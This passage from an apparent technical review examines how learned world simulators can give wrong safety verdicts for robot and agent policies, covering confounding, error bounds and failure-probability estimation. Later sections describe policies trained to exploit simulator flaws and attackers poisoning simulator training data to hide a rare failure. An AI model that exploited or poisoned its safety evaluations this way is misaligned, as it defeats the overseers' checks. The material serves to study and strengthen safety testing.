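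*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) nevertheless argues for the stronger conclusion that effective world models must encode causal structure. It distinguishes errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. Its main test case is medicine, where doctors can't experiment freely and mistakes may be irreversible. To help choose a treatment, a simulator has to predict how a disease would develop under treatments the patient has not received. Medical records also resemble the cart's log, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill the patient is. Chen and Zhu want developers to build in biological constraints, such as viable ranges of blood pressure and rules for how the body processes drugs.

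The medical case is convincing that a simulator must predict the effects of treatments correctly, but it doesn't establish that the simulator must model the biology behind them. Chen and Zhu recommend judging world models mainly by how well they support decisions, for example by whether robot policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality. A simulator could pass that test without a faithful mechanism. Biological constraints can also be wrong. Chen and Zhu give a tumour that shrinks without treatment as an example of a biologically impossible prediction, but this occasionally happens in real patients. A simulator that ruled it out would slightly overestimate the benefit of treatment.

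A better reason to want the whole mechanism is that people forget things when they specify a task. If nobody thinks of the wet floor, a simulator with the right law of friction at least has an input that can represent it. A faithful mechanism therefore helps protect against omissions, but this doesn't show that every sound verdict requires one.

### Models with less information than the policy

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem behind the cart's log in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They study partial models, which save computation by leaving out some of what the agent observes. If the policy chose its actions using information that the model doesn't receive, that information can act as a confounder, a hidden influence on both action and outcome.

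In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns nothing, so an agent that always hugs earns 0.25 on average. But if the training data come from an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model that leaves out the type of bear predicts that a hug earns nearly 1. Suppose the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Staying at home is better, because even an agent that hugs only teddies averages 0.5 in the forest. In tests, a planner that used the flawed model kept going to the forest.

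Rezende and colleagues also generated 500 random policies for the forest and worked out what a model would learn from each. The better the policy, the more unrealistically optimistic the flawed model's predictions became. This is a problem for safety testing because companies prefer careful operators. If the cart's operators never drove fast on a wet floor, their log would contain no overruns.

Their remedy is to give the model a variable that lies between the policy's information and its action. One option is the action that the policy intended, before a random override that sometimes replaces it. Suppose a device on the cart does this on one run in ten, choosing between the two speeds at random. The operators intend to drive fast on 71.5% of runs, and the cart overruns on 2.1% of those if it does go fast. They intend to drive slowly on the other 28.5%, and if the device makes the cart go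 fast on one of those, it always overruns. Weighting the two rates by how often each intention occurs gives

0.715 × 2.1% + 0.285 × 100% = 30%,

which is correct, although the model still has no record of the floor. The intention to slow down carries the necessary information.

However, in 1,000 runs, the device used for this correction would make the cart go fast on about 14 that the operators meant to drive slowly, and all 14 would end past the line. Developers can also read an intended action from a program more easily than from a person. And as Rezende and colleagues acknowledge, the method makes the model robust only to changes in the policy, not to other changes in the environment. A corrected model would therefore make wrong predictions if the floor became wet on 60% of runs.

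### Causal confusion

A model can also go wrong when the log contains the decisive variable, because another variable in the log may predict the outcome just as well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its input images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light never comes on unless the network brakes first. A network trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

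They found the same pattern in earlier results from GTA V, a video game with nearly photorealistic traffic. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the two networks drove, the one that received the path covered only about half as much distance as the other and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot. Accuracy at predicting recorded driving was therefore a poor guide to how well a network drove.

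These experiments concern policies rather than simulators, but a driving simulator also has to predict other drivers. If it learns their behaviour from recordings, a simulated driver might respond to its own brake light instead of to the car under test. Mistaking the cause of a physical effect can be less serious. A simulator that predicts slowing from the brake light instead of the pedal may be right for every policy as long as the light works. It would be wrong in a test with a broken bulb, so the mistake matters only if the declared task includes such a test.

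To resolve the confusion, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset either by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting different versions of the network act and comparing their rewards. Both methods require evidence beyond the original recordings.

### Training with and without interventions

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) measured the effect of a hidden common cause in an artificial system whose true equations were known. Song and Cai compared a model that learned only from observation with one that had the correct causal structure. Without confounding, the two predicted the results of interventions about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.043 and 0.040. At the strongest confounding, the observational model's error was 16.3, while the causal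 model's was still 0.040. Song and Cai also prove that, for linear systems of this type, more observational data can't remove the error. The error can shrink if some observed variable indicates the hidden cause well, as a camera image of a mop and bucket might for the cart.

Training data can also lack the relevant interventions. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), Dyer, Bishop and colleagues report detailed results for three surrogates of the epidemic model, with lockdowns that last five steps. One surrogate used the classical epidemic equations, one was a neural network, and one passed the output of the equations through a network. They trained each surrogate once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without them. The table gives the mean squared errors in tenths, each the median of five attempts.

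| Surrogate | Training data | Error on mixed test runs | Error on test runs without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | No lockdowns | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations | Mixed | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Network | No lockdowns | 49.4 | 3.0 |
| Network | Mixed | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Equations and network | No lockdowns | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Equations and network | Mixed | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The surrogates trained without lockdowns did best on runs without one and badly on the mixed runs. They also ranked the options poorly. In the original model, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none, so "no lockdown" should rank as the worst option. The network trained without lockdowns never ranked it worst in five attempts, and once ranked it best. None of the surrogates trained on the mixture ranked it best, although the one with only equations failed to rank it worst in two of five attempts.

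The surrogates failed because their training data had no examples of a sudden change in the infection rate. Hidden common causes can't explain the failures, because the researchers set the epidemic's parameters at random in both sets of training runs. After the researchers added examples of sudden changes, the network predicted the effects of lockdowns well without any built-in theory of epidemics. The surrogate with only the classical equations had more than twice the network's error, presumably because those equations ignore which people are neighbours. But when the training data contained no lockdowns, the equations cut the error by more than half. A plausible mechanism was therefore most useful where data on interventions were missing. Dyer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on ordinary runs minor, but the error on those runs rose fourfold for the surrogate with only equations.

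Better causal information doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Song and Cai also tested language-model agents on 134 simulated household tasks. Agents with the true causal structure completed 42.5% of the tasks, only one task more than agents without any world model (41.8%). A version that also used causal predictions to check and revise each action completed 49.6%.

### What capable agents must have learned

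So far, causal knowledge has been useful or necessary in particular cases. A group of theorems has a more general conclusion, that an agent can't do well in enough different situations without learning a causal model.

The cart illustrates the main idea. Suppose a run at 3 m/s scores 1 point if the cart stops in time and loses 4 if it overruns, while a slow run scores 0. The agent must choose a speed without seeing the floor. Driving fast is the better choice only if the floor is wet on less than 20% of runs. Now suppose the agent is told that someone will dry the floor with probability *q* before each run. If the floor would otherwise be wet 30% of the time, it is now wet with probability 0.3 × (1 − *q*), and the best choice switches from slow to fast at *q* = 1/3. An observer who knows the scores and sees the agent switch there can calculate that the floor is normally wet on 0.2/(1 − 1/3)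 = 30% of runs. The agent must have this information in some form to switch at the right point.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, generalize this to all the variables that influence the payoff. An agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that if the regret is at most δ after every intervention in a large set, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and if the regret is zero, the model is exact. An agent for the cart with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.37, which would give estimates for the wet floor between 28.6% and 31.6%. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies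 with low regret.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must do well after every local intervention on every environment variable, and every random mixture of them. A local intervention sets or shifts a variable without reference to the others.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. (An agent that does well without being told would also do well if told, so this assumption costs little.)
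- The best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are.
- The decision doesn't change the environment variables that affect the payoff. The cart's speed, for example, doesn't make the floor wet.

The result also has rare exceptions, which require finely tuned probabilities. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the environment, as a robot's usually do. The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent that copes with only a few changes may have learned only some of the causes.

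Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new environments with new goals. Their agent has to pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. One can then test it with bets. For the cart, the agent might have to commit to "at most *k* overruns in the next 100 fast runs" or to "more than *k*". If it switches from one bet to the other near *k* = 30, it must have information about the 30% overrun rate. In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered probability is at most

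√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

This guarantee is weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 1%, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the recovered model might give the accident a probability of zero. Limiting the error to 0.1 points would require sequences of about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that agents don't need to learn such low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its action doesn't need to learn transition probabilities.

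An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose the floor and the air in a building always become damp at the same time. The agent can pursue any goal if it knows how often they become damp after each of its actions. To predict how adding a dehumidifier would affect the floor, it must also know whether the air makes the floor damp or the floor makes the air damp.

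Both theorems require the agent to do well on every intervention or goal that the proof uses. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over a family of bets and allows the agent to act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to random policies and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe. Nayebi's guarantee covers only the average error, so the estimate for one dangerous transition could still be badly wrong. Nayebi gives the recovered probabilities a causal meaning by assuming that choosing an action is at least approximately an intervention. The operators' log violates this assumption because their choice of speed depended on the floor.

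### From agents to simulators

These theorems concern what an agent has learned, and an agent's knowledge doesn't improve the simulator used to test it. A robot may have learned to recognize a wet floor by its reflections, while the simulator was trained on a log that doesn't record whether the floor was wet. The robot's competence can make the problem worse, because a later simulator trained on the robot's runs would have few examples of overruns at high speed.

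The theorems apply to a simulator when an agent plans in it to find a policy for each new situation. If those policies have low regret across a large enough set of interventions, the simulator must contain the causal information that the policies reveal.

Similar reasoning leads to a weaker result for a simulator that only gives verdicts. Suppose the policy always drives at 3 m/s, the safety property allows overruns on 10% of runs, and someone dries the floor with probability *q*. The policy becomes safe at *q* = 2/3, where 0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.1. A simulator that models the drying correctly gives the right verdict for every *q* only if its normal wet-floor rate is exactly 30%. If it only has to be sound, any higher rate also works. If the declared task includes only *q* = 0, any rate above 10% gives the right verdict. How much a simulator must get right about causes therefore depends on how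 many interventions the declared task contains and whether the simulator must also avoid false alarms.

### Attributing harm

An accident investigator needs to know how one particular run would have ended if the policy had acted differently. The investigator may not be able to work this out from the average effects of actions.

Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, recommend two measures for simulated online communities that also suit accidents. Let *X* = 1 mean that the suspected cause was present and *Y* = 1 that the harm occurred. Let *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ be the outcomes that the same run would have without and with the cause. The probability of necessity,

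PN = *P*(*Y*₀ = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1),

is the probability that a run with the cause and the harm would have been harmless without the cause. The probability of sufficiency,

PS = *P*(*Y*₁ = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0),

is the probability that a harmless run without the cause would have ended in harm with it. An investigator of a single incident needs PN, while someone who wants to know how reliably a factor produces harm needs PS.

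Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the cause, but two assumptions make the measures easy to calculate. Exogeneity requires that nothing else that affects the outcome influenced whether the cause was present. Monotonicity requires that the cause never prevents harm. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the rates of harm with and without the cause, then

PN = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀).

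In an example from Goyal and colleagues, 30% of simulated discussions escalate to severe harassment without a bot that replies to the first uncivil message, and 8% do so with it. With the bot's absence as the suspected cause, the probability of necessity (PN) is 73%, so most of the discussions that escalated without the bot would not have escalated with it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is only 24%, because most of the discussions that did not escalate with the bot would not have escalated without it either.

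For the cart, the cause is driving at 3 m/s instead of 2.5 m/s. The true overrun rates at those speeds are 30% and 0, which gives a PN of 100% and a PS of 30%. The simulator trained on the operators' log uses 2.1% instead of 30%. It still gets PN right, since slow carts never overrun, but its PS is only 2.1%. For the runs in the log, the true PS is 100%, not 30%, because exogeneity fails there. The operators drove slowly only when the floor was wet, so all 285 slow runs would have overrun at 3 m/s.

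Without monotonicity, the formulas give only lower bounds. For the two braking programs with equal crash rates, the formula gives a PN of 0% for choosing program A over program B, but the true value is 100% if B would have prevented every crash that happened under A.

A simulator can repeat a run with only the action changed. Goyal and colleagues propose such paired runs, but caution that the results hold for the real world only as far as the simulator matches it. A simulator can match the crash rates of both braking programs and still get PN wrong. For example, it could draw a random number between 0 and 1, predict a crash under program A if the number is below ½, and apply the same rule for program B to either the same number or one minus that number. PN is 0 in the first version, because the programs crash in the same runs, and 100% in the second, because they never do. Nayebi proves that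 knowing the exact probability of each result of each action is not, in general, enough to determine what a different action would have done in the same run. That also requires knowing, or assuming, how the hidden conditions of a run affect the outcome of each action.

A faithful mechanism is hardest to replace when the question is what would have happened under different conditions. If an investigator finds the cart past the line and the floor wet, they can use the friction formula to calculate that the cart would have stopped 14 cm short of the line at 2.5 m/s.

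## How prediction errors become wrong safety verdicts

Even a simulator whose predictions are very accurate on average can give a false-safe verdict. Errors can build up over a run, they can change the verdict on runs that end close to the limit, and a policy can steer into the situations where errors are largest.

### Errors that build up over a run

The total variation distance is a common measure of the error in a single step. It is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any set of next states. Suppose this distance is at most ε for every state and action. Then over a run of *H* steps, the predicted probability of an accident differs from the real one by at most *H*ε:

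|*p*(π) − *p̂*(π)| ≤ *H*ε.

We can bound the total error by comparing a series of runs that mix the real system with the simulator. The first run uses the real system for all *H* steps. The second uses the simulator for the first step and the real system for the rest, the third uses the simulator for the first two steps, and so on until the simulator supplies every step. Each run differs from the one before it in only one step, which can change the probability of an accident by at most ε. There are *H* such changes between the first run and the last, so the total change is at most *H*ε.

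With *H* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1. This is useless if the safety property allows an accident on at most 1 run in 10,000, because the real accident rate could be as high as 10% even when the simulator predicts no accidents. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require an ε of one in a million.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the first result of this kind, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Its usual form bounds the error in total reward, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this bound grows with the square of the horizon. One wrong step can reduce the reward at every later step, whereas an accident is counted only once.

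On long runs, *H*ε overstates the possible error. With ε = 0.1%, it reaches 3 after 3,000 steps, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much probability the simulated and real distributions share. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the shared part survives each step, so the two accident probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. This bound is 95% after 3,000 steps but still 9.5% after 100. No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. If the real system has a 0.1% chance of an accident at every step and the simulator has none, the predicted rate over 100 steps is zero and the real rate is 9.5%, which equals the bound.

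Most simulators do better than this worst case. Some errors, like those in the television static, don't affect safety, and others cancel out. The policy may also rarely reach the states where the errors occur. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) weights each error by how often the policy visits that state in the simulator. If the cart simulator is accurate except during the last 5 steps before the line, where ε is 0.001, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.005.

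The bound also shrinks if the simulator never gives a possible event a near-zero probability. Developers usually train a simulator to give recorded steps a high probability, which reduces its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real system. Dann and colleagues use a standard inequality by which total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 2 in a million per step guarantees that ε is at most 0.001. Adding the divergences over 100 such steps before taking the square root gives a bound of √(0.0002/2) = 0.01, whereas adding the 100 values of ε gives 0.1. The smaller bound is still 100 times the target.

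Total variation is a poor measure of error for simulators that predict a single next state. If such a simulator always places the cart 1 mm from its true position, the predicted and real states never coincide, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. A better measure is the error in the predicted safety margin, in centimetres.

### Runs that end close to the limit

Engineers have long used fast surrogates of slow computer models to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. They draw many random sets of conditions, predict the safety margin for each and count how many margins are negative. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) does this for power grids with, for example, 100,000 sampled conditions.

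This count depends only on the sign of the margin, which a tiny error can change. Suppose a cart overruns the line by 1 mm on every run, and the simulator predicts that it stops exactly at the line. This 1 mm error makes the predicted failure rate 0% when the real one is 100%. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) gives the opposite example, in which the surrogate predicts certain failure for a system that never fails. However small its prediction errors are, a surrogate can still get the failure probability of some systems completely wrong.

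Li and Xiu conclude that simply sampling a surrogate can give wrong results, however accurate the surrogate is. They are right, but their examples are extreme. The real margin is exactly zero in every case in one example and in half the cases in the other. If a system's margin is rarely close to zero, a more accurate surrogate eventually gives a more accurate estimate of the failure probability.

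The reasoning in their proof leads to a bound that separates the two situations. Let *h* be the real margin, *ĥ* the predicted one and γ any positive distance. If *h* and *ĥ* have different signs, then either *ĥ* is within γ of zero or the two differ by more than γ. Therefore

|*P*(*ĥ* < 0) − *P*(*h* < 0)| ≤ *P*(|*ĥ*| ≤ γ) + *P*(|*ĥ* − *h*| > γ).

A larger γ increases the first term and reduces the second. Suppose the cart's speed and tyres vary, so that its predicted margin follows a bell curve with a mean of 43 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The simulator then predicts an overrun on about 1 run in 117,000. If its errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 cm, setting γ = 5 cm gives an upper bound on the real rate of 0.8 in 10,000, just within the target. If the standard deviation of the errors is 3 cm, the best γ is about 11 cm, and the bound is about 9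 in 10,000. If those errors were independent of the predictions, the real rate would be only 0.2 in 10,000, but the bound has to allow for errors that fall mostly on the runs with small margins.

### Running the real model near the limit

Li and Xiu's remedy is to accept the sign of the surrogate's predicted margin only when that margin is more than γ from zero. Otherwise they run the original model under the same conditions and use its result. This removes the first term of the bound and leaves only the chance that the prediction is off by more than γ. For the cart with a typical error of 1 cm and γ = 5 cm, about 70 of a million simulated runs would need to be rerun on the original model.

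But this calculation assumed a bell curve, and someone who knows only the average size of the errors needs a much larger γ. Li and Xiu prove that the estimate is within a tolerance *t* of the truth if γ is greater than the root-mean-square error divided by √*t*. With a root-mean-square error of 1 cm and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, γ has to exceed 100 cm. Almost all of the cart's predicted margins are within 100 cm of zero, so the engineers would have to repeat almost every run for real.

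Because the size of the errors is often unknown, Li and Xiu also propose an iterative version. It replaces the surrogate's results with the original model's, 100 runs at a time, starting with the runs whose predicted margin is closest to zero, and stops when the estimate no longer changes. They tested it on a simple equation for decay at a random rate, with a true failure probability of 0.35%. The surrogates were polynomials, and higher degrees usually fit better. The errors in the table are relative to the result of a million runs of the original model.

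| Degree of the surrogate | Runs of the original model | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 0.57 percentage points |
| 3 | 28,700 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 600 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |

With the best surrogates, a few hundred runs gave the same answer as a million. But with a degree-5 surrogate, the method stopped after 1,000 runs, when the estimate was still off by about 70% of the true value. A batch may leave the estimate unchanged only because the surrogate's mistakes lie further from zero. In *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach*, Li, Feng and Wang (2023) use a neural network as the surrogate and stop only after several batches with little change.

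The original model in these studies is a computer program that can repeat any conditions exactly. For a learned simulator, the equivalent is a real test under conditions where the policy nearly fails, which may be dangerous or hard to set up. The method also can't find large errors far from the limit. On the wet floor, the simulator trained on the dry floor still predicts a margin of 43 cm, too far from zero for anyone to choose that run for a real test. Such cases belong to the second term of the bound, and limiting that term requires knowing how large the errors can be, including those from missing causes.

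Recent work mostly aims to save runs of the original model. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015) divides the range of conditions into pieces and fits a simple surrogate to each. *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) keeps one surrogate for the whole range and adds local ones near the limit. To fit the local surrogates, the original model is run at a few well-chosen points there instead of for every doubtful case. This takes fewer runs, but the verdict on most doubtful cases then depends on a surrogate again.

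Importance sampling saves runs in another way. Engineers sample more of the conditions in which they expect failures and give each of those results less weight to compensate. They often train a surrogate first to find these conditions. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) argues that the computationally intensive runs used to train the surrogate can't be reused to estimate the failure probability, because the surrogate has to fit well everywhere, not just near failure.

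Another family of methods runs the original model where the sign of the predicted margin is least certain. The surrogate gives a standard deviation with every prediction, and engineers choose the run whose predicted margin is the fewest standard deviations from zero. They stop when all the remaining predictions are at least two standard deviations from zero. Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) point out in *AK-MCS-C2* that this standard deviation is only as reliable as the surrogate's assumptions. They replace it with conformal prediction intervals, calculated from the surrogate's errors on known runs when it is fitted without those runs. The intervals also give lower and upper bounds on the failure probability.

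Jaber and colleagues call these bounds certified, which seems too strong for rare accidents. They guarantee that an interval contains the real margin with probability at least 1 − 2α. If α is 5%, the interval may miss the real margin on up to 10% of runs, so the guarantee can't by itself support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Like other guarantees based on recorded runs, it also assumes that those runs are typical of new ones. Deliberately choosing runs near the limit undermines that assumption.

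### Fixed, selected and trained policies

So far, we have assumed that the policy is unrelated to the simulator's errors. This is reasonable if the engineers finalized the policy before anyone ran it in the simulator, but not if they used the simulator to choose it.

Suppose a simulator wrongly passes 1 unsafe braking program in 1,000. If engineers test one unsafe program, the chance of a false-safe verdict is 0.1%. Now suppose they test 2,000 fast programs, all unsafe, and a few slow, safe ones, and release the fastest program that passes. If the simulator's mistakes are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one unsafe program passes, in which case the engineers release an unsafe program. The simulator's error rate is the same in both cases, but choosing the fastest program that passes favours the unsafe programs it wrongly passed.

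Training can produce a policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator, even if no engineer would have listed that policy as a candidate, because it changes the policy step by step in whatever direction the simulator rewards. Researchers call this simulator exploitation. One example is the planner that drove the cart into a wall missing from its simulator. The policy doesn't have to represent the flaw as a flaw, because the optimizer favors high predicted rewards whether or not they are accurate.

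The *H*ε bound would also cover trained policies if ε held for every state and action, but developers usually measure the average error on the simulator's training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives a version of the simulation lemma with two terms, one for the model's error on that data and one for how far the policy under test departs from the logging policy. Training a policy in the simulator can increase the second term without changing the first.

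Dann and colleagues express the same problem with a coverage constant κ. The policy must visit each combination of state and action at most κ times as often as that combination appears in the data. The average error under the policy is then at most κ times the average error on the data. In the operators' log, the cart drove fast on a wet floor on 1.5% of runs, while a policy that always drives fast does so on 30%, so κ is at least 20. If the log had contained no such runs, no finite κ would exist and there would be no guarantee.

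### Training the simulator against the worst policy

Dann and colleagues want developers to train simulators with exploitation in mind. Ordinary training reduces the average prediction error. They propose choosing the simulator *P̂* that makes the largest error in value over all policies of interest as small as possible:

min over *P̂* of max over π of |*V*(π) − *V̂*(π)|.

This is a game between a developer who improves the simulator and an opponent who looks for the policy with the largest prediction error. If *V* is the probability of an accident, a small error for that policy means that no policy, including one trained in the simulator, can have a much higher accident rate than the simulator predicts.

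Finding the opponent's best policy sounds hopeless, because nobody can try them all. Dann and colleagues make it manageable by turning it into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Let *e*(*s*, *a*) be the simulator's error for one step, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the predicted next states, on average, to match the real ones. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes the simulator's value by at most *L*. Switching from the simulator to the real system one step at a time, as in the derivation of *H*ε, then gives

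|*V*(π) − *V̂*(π)| ≤ *L* × (average total of *e*(*s*, *a*) over real runs of π),

with later errors counting for less. The total on the right has the same form as a total reward. An agent that acts in the real environment and earns *e*(*s*, *a*) at each step will therefore learn to go where the simulator is wrong, and any standard learning algorithm can train it.

Dann and colleagues' theorem proves only an upper bound, although they call the result a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent. The policy that collects the most error may not be the one whose value is most wrong. For instance, if a simulator leaves out the television static, an agent could earn a large reward by switching the television on, although the static affects nothing else. The bound also requires a finite *L*. If *V* is the probability that the cart crosses the line, moving the cart a millimetre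 can change *V* from 0 to 1, so a finite *L* may not exist.

The method repeats a cycle. The agent collects real steps, a second network called a critic learns to tell them from simulated ones, and the developer updates the simulator to make the two harder to tell apart. The agent then trains to reach the places where the critic still detects differences. In a small demonstration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blew. The first data came from random behaviour and hardly covered the gap. The critic located the errors at the wall and in the wind, the agent collected data there in the next rounds, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

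Dann and colleagues then tried the method on five simulated control tasks, from a pendulum to a running robot. The initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits. The new method reduced an ordinary simulator's error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The average error also fell in four of the five tasks. For the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have chosen the worse simulator for a safety test.

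The ordinary simulators in this comparison had only the initial data, while the new method could collect more from the sensitive regions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better data. A factor of two is also small compared with the factor of 1,000 between the *H*ε bound and its target.

A second experiment was fairer because both methods could take a million steps in the environment. The ordinary simulator learned from data that an agent collected while pursuing reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator and ran them in the original environment. Policies trained in the new method's simulator came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary simulator failed in three. This is good evidence that the choice of data affects how easily policies exploit a simulator, though the experiment measured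 reward, not accidents.

The method is harder to apply to a real robot. In these experiments, the "real" environment was a computer simulation, where an agent could look for problems without hurting anyone. On a real robot, the same search would mean deliberately trying actions with unpredictable results. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume developers can collect new data freely.

They also reward their agent for the original task, to keep its search away from irrelevant behaviour such as the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen. A safety tester might not want this restriction, because for someone standing next to the robot, that motion could be the most important thing to predict.

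### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors only through its own actions, while an attacker may be able to manipulate data, observations or other interfaces. Wang and colleagues distinguish failures caused this way from those that arise without an attacker, for example from incomplete data. The published attacks they list cover every stage of a world model's use, from the training data to later updates.

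Suppose the cart's camera looks for a painted mark 1.2 m before the line, and the policy brakes there. If someone moves the mark 50 cm closer to the line, the cart has 70 cm left. It needs 77 cm even on a dry floor, so it overruns by at least 7 cm. A simulator trained on ordinary runs has no misplaced marks in its training data. If marks move by accident once in a billion runs, this omission hardly affects the predicted accident rate, and the simulator may be sound for any reasonable limit on that rate. But an attacker can move the mark on every run, and the cart would then overrun every time.

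A declared task that includes attackers must therefore specify which inputs they can change and by how much, such as moving the mark by up to 50 cm. A policy then counts as safe only if it is safe under every permitted change, however unlikely that change is to happen by accident. In the minimax objective, the search for the worst policy becomes a search for the worst combination of policy and attack.

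Guarantees based on averages don't carry over to such a task. A margin error that exceeds γ on only 1 run in 100,000 is reassuring when chance selects the runs, but an attacker who can create the conditions for that error may cause it every time. The *H*ε bound still holds as long as ε covers every situation the attacker can produce.

Attackers may also target the simulator. Someone who can alter the training data might make the simulator wrong in one rare situation they choose and leave it accurate almost everywhere else. Random test runs would probably miss that situation, and the simulator's average error would look normal. More test runs of the same kind would add little, so engineers who want to rule out such an attack have to know where the training data came from and who could change it.

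## How simulated verdicts compare with real-world tests

Several teams have run the same policies in a simulator and on real robots, and they often summarize the comparison with a single correlation. A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct safety verdicts. Suppose three policies cause accidents on 2%, 4% and 6% of real runs, and a simulator predicts 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is 1, but if the safety property allows accidents on at most 3% of runs, the simulator passes all three policies when only the first should pass. We therefore need to check separately whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, predicts the right rates, and reproduces the way policies fail in reality.

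### Ranking policies by success

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement on ranking. The team trained a video simulator on recordings of a robot arm and ran eight publicly available policies in it. Each run lasted 30 seconds and began with the opening camera images of a real trial from RoboArena, a leaderboard on which people compare policies on real robots. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, scored the 4,186 generated runs from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989 for the policies' scores and 0.970 for their ranks. Eight policies is a small sample, but if they are typical, the 95% interval for the score correlation still runs from about 0.94 to 0.998.

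The correlation depended on the scoring method. It fell to 0.901 when GPT-4o judged only success or failure, and was 0.944 when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged progress. In this simulator, objects sometimes vanish when the gripper touches them. The scoring rules give partial credit when this happens, so that a policy doesn't lose all its points for the simulator's error. This is sensible for comparing policies, but many accidents happen during or after contact, and a run that breaks down there gives no evidence about them. The rules also don't penalize side effects, so a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the goal can still score 5.

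*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes a similar test with eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The team used five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each run succeeded. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. The team then tested the strongest version with either a new background, a small toy as a distraction, a large toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce success most. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86, though with so few conditions a correlation of that size could arise by chance.

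*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator that learns a room's appearance from camera recordings but uses a conventional physics engine to move the robot and the objects. Two policies were compared on three tasks in each of three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated runs per policy in each comparison. In 8 of the 9 comparisons, the policy that did better in simulation also did better in the real tests. Random guessing would match at least that many only 2% of the time. In the ninth, the policies succeeded in 8 and 7 of their 20 real runs, so the real tests don't establish which one is better.

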